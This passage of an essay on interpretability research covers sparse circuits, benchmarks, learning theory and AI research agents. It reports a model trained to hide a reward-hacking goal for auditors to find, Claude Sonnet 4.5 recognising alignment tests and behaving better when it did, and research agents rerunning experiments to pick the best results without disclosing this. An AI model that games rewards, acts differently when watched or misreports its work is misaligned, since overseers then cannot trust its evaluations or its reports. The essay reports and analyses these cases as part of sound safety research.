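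*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that a large share of the weights in sparse models have their own explanation, while most weights in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, do not. That share includes all the zero weights, which need no explanation, and a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones. Even a complete set of such explanations would only be a parts list, like the one Lazebnik's biologists made of the radio.

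Among work on trained networks, these circuits come closest to Newell's first proposal, a model complete enough to perform the task. Anyone can run the quotation-mark circuit by itself and check whether it gets the answer right. Newell never suggested redesigning the system under study to make it easier to understand, an option psychologists hardly had with their subjects.

### Looking for something that somebody put there

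Researchers can also build a network around a mechanism they already know and see whether their tools find it. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a program that converts short pieces of code into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. A tool that can't recover the code from such a network has failed the test. Success is weaker evidence that the tool will work on a trained model, because weights produced by training are much messier than those Tracr produces.

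In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues published MIB, a benchmark for comparing tools on the same problems. One of its tests is whether a tool can find where a model stores a particular piece of information. They tried sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. These features worked no better than the model's own neurons, and a method that learned from labelled examples did best. Most of the models in the benchmark were ordinary trained ones, so the scores mainly depend on how well a tool predicts the effects of interventions, and a good score doesn't guarantee a true explanation, as with Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks.

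In the most realistic tests so far, researchers have hidden a goal in a model for others to find. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one such test, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training. For instance, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams looked for the goal without being told what it was, and three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

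The result is impressive, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, so we can't credit interpretability tools alone. The goal they found is also a fact about what the model tends to do, and they didn't have to explain how the model recognised a chance to pursue it. In a harder exercise, teams would have to work out which of two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour was hidden in the model.

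None of Newell's proposals included a test like this. Psychologists can tell someone to add by counting on from the larger number, but they can't be sure the person will always do so. A network built with Tracr runs only the program its makers compiled into it.

### Laws instead of parts

Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and some researchers hope for similar laws for neural networks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the sparse models, mentions two candidates. Singular learning theory might explain why networks do well on examples they weren't trained on, and computational mechanics might explain how beliefs about the input are arranged inside them.

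Singular learning theory comes from the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It describes an ideal learner that weighs how well each kind of solution fits the data against how complicated the solution is. For *n* training examples, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly

*nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the average error and λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. A solution that tolerates many different settings has a low λ.

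Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a better one has an error of 0.49 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples, the crude solution has the lower total because the small gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the extra complexity. The totals are equal at about 42,600 examples, and beyond that the better solution's is lower. The odds change abruptly around that point, from roughly 22,000 to 1 in favour of the crude solution about 1,100 examples before it to the same odds in favour of the better one about 1,100 examples after it. A smooth law can therefore produce a sudden change in what a network does, which is relevant to the debate over whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually.

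But real networks, unlike this ideal learner, start from random weights and improve them in small steps. Researchers also have to estimate λ, which is difficult in large networks. And the formula has no term for how either solution works, so it might predict when a network will change its method of adding without explaining either method.

The work on beliefs examines the network's internal activity more directly. A simple example has two machines that print letters. One prints *x* 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. A reader who doesn't know which machine is printing, and starts out thinking both equally likely, should assign the first machine a probability of 80% after one *x* and 94% after two. Anyone who predicts the letters as well as possible must keep track of this probability somehow. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a more complicated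 process of this kind. They calculated that the beliefs of an ideal predictor would form a fractal, and they found that fractal in the network's activity.

The theory specified what to look for before anybody examined the inside of the network, which is an advantage over collecting features one at a time. This was possible because the researchers had designed the process that produced the letters. Nobody has a comparable description of the process that produces human writing. The theory also predicts only what the network represents, not how its layers calculate it.

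Interest in such theories continued into 2026, when researchers held a workshop on using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. Newell proposed nothing like these theories either. He wanted a detailed program for the mind, whereas a theory of learning might explain why very different programs share certain properties.

### Is the full mechanism worth pursuing?

Other researchers doubt that the parts of a large model will ever yield a useful account of it. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), in part as a reply to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had argued that nobody can stop AI but people can still steer it, and he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

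Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model fill about a terabyte, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind fits in less than a kilobyte, a compression of more than a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller. They also worry that the explanation would leave out how the model handles unusual cases, which account for much of its complexity and are often dangerous.

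The arithmetic is a good argument against expecting one paragraph to explain a whole model. It is a weaker argument against a large collection of explanations, each covering one behaviour. A simple explanation can also capture unusual cases. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit can be described in two sentences, and it showed that the model would fail on long lists.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. This is a better argument for choosing the right level of description than for giving up on mechanisms. Weather forecasts rely on equations for how heat, pressure and moisture move the air, and these describe a mechanism whose parts are much larger than molecules. The alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, representation engineering, looks for patterns across many neurons that correlate with a property such as honesty,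 then strengthens or weakens them. This can change a model's behavior without explaining the mechanism that produces it.

Their strongest evidence is a record of disappointing results. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, but it highlighted nearly the same parts after researchers randomized some of the network's layers. In 2021 researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have one clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different meaning on another set. DeepMind researchers spent months finding some of the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and their explanation worked less well when they changed the task's format slightly.

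Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns from interpretability research have been close to zero is too harsh. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University lists cases in which the research led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, the components that let a model continue a repeated sequence, helped researchers improve a rival kind of network. These cases show that partial findings can be useful, but they aren't evidence that the findings will eventually combine into a full account.

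DeepMind's own team reached a similar judgement in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, including their own. They now planned to choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which give a clear result on today's models.

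Their favourite example came from Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour, run before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had learned to recognise the tests. Jack Lindsey's team calculated the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts, which gave a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better than this simple subtraction.

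This did not require knowing how Claude recognises a test. But the less researchers know about what they changed, the harder it is to interpret the 8%. Some of the bad behaviour might be a side effect of disturbing the model, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help to rule this out.

The DeepMind team had worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024, and they regret judging the results by how accurately the features reproduced a model's activity, without knowing how much error was acceptable. They learned more from testing the features on tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs in a model's activity of whether it can recall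 any facts about a person.

Judging methods by their performance on a task can also mislead. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones on a measurable task, the winners will survive whether or not they led to understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected impact, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small steps.

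The pragmatists do leave room for understanding, since their list of acceptable tasks includes finding a hidden goal and testing a risky prediction drawn from a hypothesis about the model. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists would count by that standard. The dispute is partly about how soon an account of a mechanism must be shown to be useful.

The ambitious essay compares understanding a model to using a proper debugger. A programmer without one prints a few values at a time, gains a few bits of information from each run and can easily be misled. This is almost exactly Newell's complaint, applied to software. The essay also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works now.

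The essay also measures progress by comparing the sparse models with earlier work. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all, and they didn't try to explain the neurons. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. According to the essay, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier team explained an existing model while OpenAI's team trained a new one to be readable, and every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far.

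One sceptical reply asked what "fully understand" could mean. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, the sceptic wrote, it is hard to see how it differs from the pragmatic aim. That seems right about the largest models, but it doesn't weaken the case for small ones. The nearer goal proposed in the ambitious essay is a readable model as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. An account of that model would cover many tasks performed by one system, which is what Newell wanted from his third proposal.

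Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already set out how much the ambitious programme lacked, including better ways to divide up a network and to check explanations. They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and other organisations, and included Nanda, whose team changed direction eleven months later. The two camps agree about most of the problems, but the pragmatists doubt that anyone will solve them soon enough.

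### Can AI agents do the work?

Newell once imagined multiplying his colleagues' output until retirement and asked where psychology would then be. AI agents could multiply research output in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) reports that AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

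Testing more hypotheses isn't necessarily better, because most of the positive results may be wrong. Suppose agents test 10,000 hypotheses about a model, of which 1% are true. If each test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, 80 true hypotheses and 495 false ones will pass, so 86% of the positive results will be wrong. A researcher who spent a day checking each one would need more than two years of working days. Repeating every positive test would leave 64 true hypotheses and about 25 false ones, but only if the errors are independent. Ten times as many agents would find ten times as many true hypotheses, but the proportion of errors would stay the same.

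A lot therefore depends on how well agents choose experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model under test described experiments and another model carried them out, so skill at coding hardly mattered. It compared 20 models with the best attempt on each task by one of 24 human experts. A model that needed 20 hours on a computer chip to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours had a multiplier of 2.

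On tasks with a clear score, the best agents now search more efficiently than experts do. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

They were worse at judging what they had found. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

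The submissions also contained little that was new. An AI judge sorted 540 of them by novelty and found none with a component missing from the existing literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs had no new components either. The judge also found none in the experts' submissions, so this weakness isn't peculiar to AI. Nearly three-quarters of the experts' submissions combined known methods, and most of the rest followed a single known recipe.

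*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether models can invent. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen, and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. After adjusting for how slow Sol's method was, Epoch AI found that it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no gain. Two newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better but still fell short of it.

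Both of the original models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. In its notes, Fable 5 described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent that runs a useless method ten times and reports the best run will show an average gain of about 1.5 standard deviations. Neither model properly explained its reruns and selection in its write-up, so people had to check everything. A single case can't establish how often agents do this, but thousands of agents would multiply this sort of error.

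Explaining a model is probably harder to automate than improving one, because no program can score whether an explanation is right. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a similar situation by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Agents also have trouble judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish, and found that the proposals matched the broad directions of the published work much better than its concrete approaches.

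Peer review won't necessarily filter out the bad results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that produced a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. Clune warns that such systems could overwhelm reviewers and add noise to the literature.

Agents might help more with connecting experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the limit set by random noise. An agent that predicts well can skip experiments with predictable results. It could also flag a new result that conflicts with old ones, which Newell's colleagues had no practical way to do across hundreds of papers.

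Agents could do the same for explanations if researchers wrote them in a form that a computer can run. Every new experiment on a model could then test all the existing accounts of it, much as Gobet and Lane wanted for cognitive architectures. Accounts in words would not be enough, and *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, cautions that a model's own written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happens inside it. A computer can already run sparse circuits. Gao and colleagues suspect that the obstacle to automation is the lack of simple units like these for describing a model's computations.
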